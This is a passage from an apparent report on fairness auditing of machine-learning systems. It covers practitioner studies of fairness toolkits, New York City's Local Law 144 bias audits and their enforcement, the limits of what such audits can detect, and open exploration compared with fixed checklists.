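Time pressure in the study may explain some of the copying, although participants said they worked the same way in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

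Several participants liked Fairlearn's dashboard. One had felt uncomfortable because the software "was doing something to the data" that they couldn't see, and relaxed once the charts appeared, but feeling at ease with a model is not evidence that it is fair. Others expected charts to help them persuade managers, which is useful because fairness work needs money and time.

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 30 practitioners as they worked on predictions about hospital patients. The ten who had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness did one task without a toolkit, received a tutorial on Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and then did a similar task with that toolkit. They rarely thought about fairness before the tutorial, but afterwards they discussed unfair predictions and compared measures.

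But some people used the toolkits uncritically. They calculated every measure on offer without considering which ones suited the problem, then declared the model satisfactory if certain values looked good. The share who took the toolkits at face value fell with experience:

| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Extensive | 2 of 11 |

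The groups are small, and experienced people may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a toolkit is least reliable for the people who most need its guidance. How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. All ten participants who had discussed it with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged measures by the use case, whereas half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every measure without considering what it meant.

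The improvement among beginners may not be due to the toolkits alone. Some participants said the interviewers' questions changed their thinking more than the software did. This supports using an independent auditor, who can ask why a team chose a measure as well as what its value is.

General-purpose checklists have a similar weakness. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) points out that such resources can lack the detail people need to apply them to a particular system.

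### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits with a much narrower scope. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers certain automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, for each race or ethnicity category, and for each combination of the two. The rate for each group is then divided by the highest:

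impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity at the top of the list, where an employer may pick only a few people to interview.

Including combinations makes the audit more informative. Suppose a tool assesses equal numbers of people in four groups and selects them at these invented rates:

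| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| White applicants | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| All applicants | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The impact ratios for sex and race are all 1, but Black women and white men each have an impact ratio of 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67.

The law meets most of the requirements for an audit, at least on paper:

| Requirement | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
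| Population | People whom the tool assessed for a job or promotion |
| Measures | Selection rates and impact ratios, fixed by the rules |
| Deployed model | The tool in use, with an audit from the past year |
| Record | A public summary of the results |
| Auditor | Independent, although the employer or vendor hires them |
| Rule for failure | None |

*local law 144 statistics* describes a ratio below 0.8 as a flag for potential adverse impact, following the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 itself sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's penalties, from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 a day for continuing ones, are for failing to follow its procedures.

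The measures are also limited. Like demographic parity, they ignore qualifications, and the audit leaves out age and disability altogether.

Compliance has been hard to verify. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies that had published audit results soon after enforcement began. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because outsiders often cannot tell whether an employer uses a tool the law covers.

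In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

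Employers now face a better-funded regulator. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among its early priorities. The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated employment tools. The added resources make enforcement more likely, but they don't yet show that more employers comply.

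### What stays outside the screen

Even an audit that meets all six requirements can examine only the people and attributes in its data. An audit under Local Law 144 compares applicants, so it cannot detect that some people never heard about a job. Liu and colleagues cite a field test of an advert for careers in science and technology. Its designers meant it to be gender-neutral, but over 20% more men than women saw it. An employer who then selected men and women at equal rates would still have an impact ratio of 1. An audit of the Adult data has the same limit, because the table leaves out people without working hours.

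Software also cannot compare groups by an attribute that nobody recorded. One of Deng and colleagues' participants noted that Swedish datasets seldom include race. An auditor working with a dataset without race would have to collect or estimate that information before calculating an impact ratio by race.

Other harms arise after the model makes a prediction. Two people may receive the same refusal, but one may go without a holiday and the other without a home. Decisions can also affect people who are not in the data, such as an applicant's children. Balayn and colleagues point out that fairness measures do not capture such differences, or whether an organisation should use a model for the task at all. They saw no sign that the toolkits made practitioners more or less likely to consider these wider harms.

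The analyst's choice of views can also hide problems. Someone who looks through 50 charts can report only the three most reassuring, and readers have no way of knowing about the other 47. Unrecorded comparisons also make false alarms more likely. In D-BIAS, the same controls can narrow a gap or widen it.

FairSight's list of rankings and FairPlay's saved moves show some of this, but they record changes to the model or data. An auditor would also need a log of the charts and subgroups the analyst looked at. A simpler protection is to publish the counts behind every group's confusion matrix, so readers can calculate the measures the report left out. That works for large groups, but for a group of two or three people it could reveal individual predictions.

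### Questions that no checklist contains

The best argument for open exploration is that a fixed list covers only the problems its writers thought of. FairVis led to married women who live with their parents, a group that Local Law 144 would never lead an auditor to examine. Facets showed the stray full stops in the Adult test labels, and a flat curve in the What-If Tool showed that an attribute wasn't reaching a production model. Either fault could invalidate an audit's results, but few fairness checklists would include them.

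Exploration also lets people use what they know. One of Deng and colleagues' participants, a former teacher, suspected that parents' jobs influence how teachers see a pupil. Parents' jobs are not a protected attribute, so a standard list would probably omit them. Deng and colleagues recommend that toolkits add interfaces like Facets and FairVis for this early stage, before an analyst has chosen a model or a measure.

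This argument supports using exploration to find questions. An analyst still has to confirm any new subgroup on other records from the deployed system, because the first answer may not be reliable. The analyst can then add the subgroup to the fixed list for the next audit.

Fixed lists have the advantage that outsiders can check whether someone has followed them. The law specifies what employers must do and publish, so the Comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential problems that the city had missed. If each employer had been free to explore its data and report whatever seemed interesting, the staff would have had no common standard for their review.
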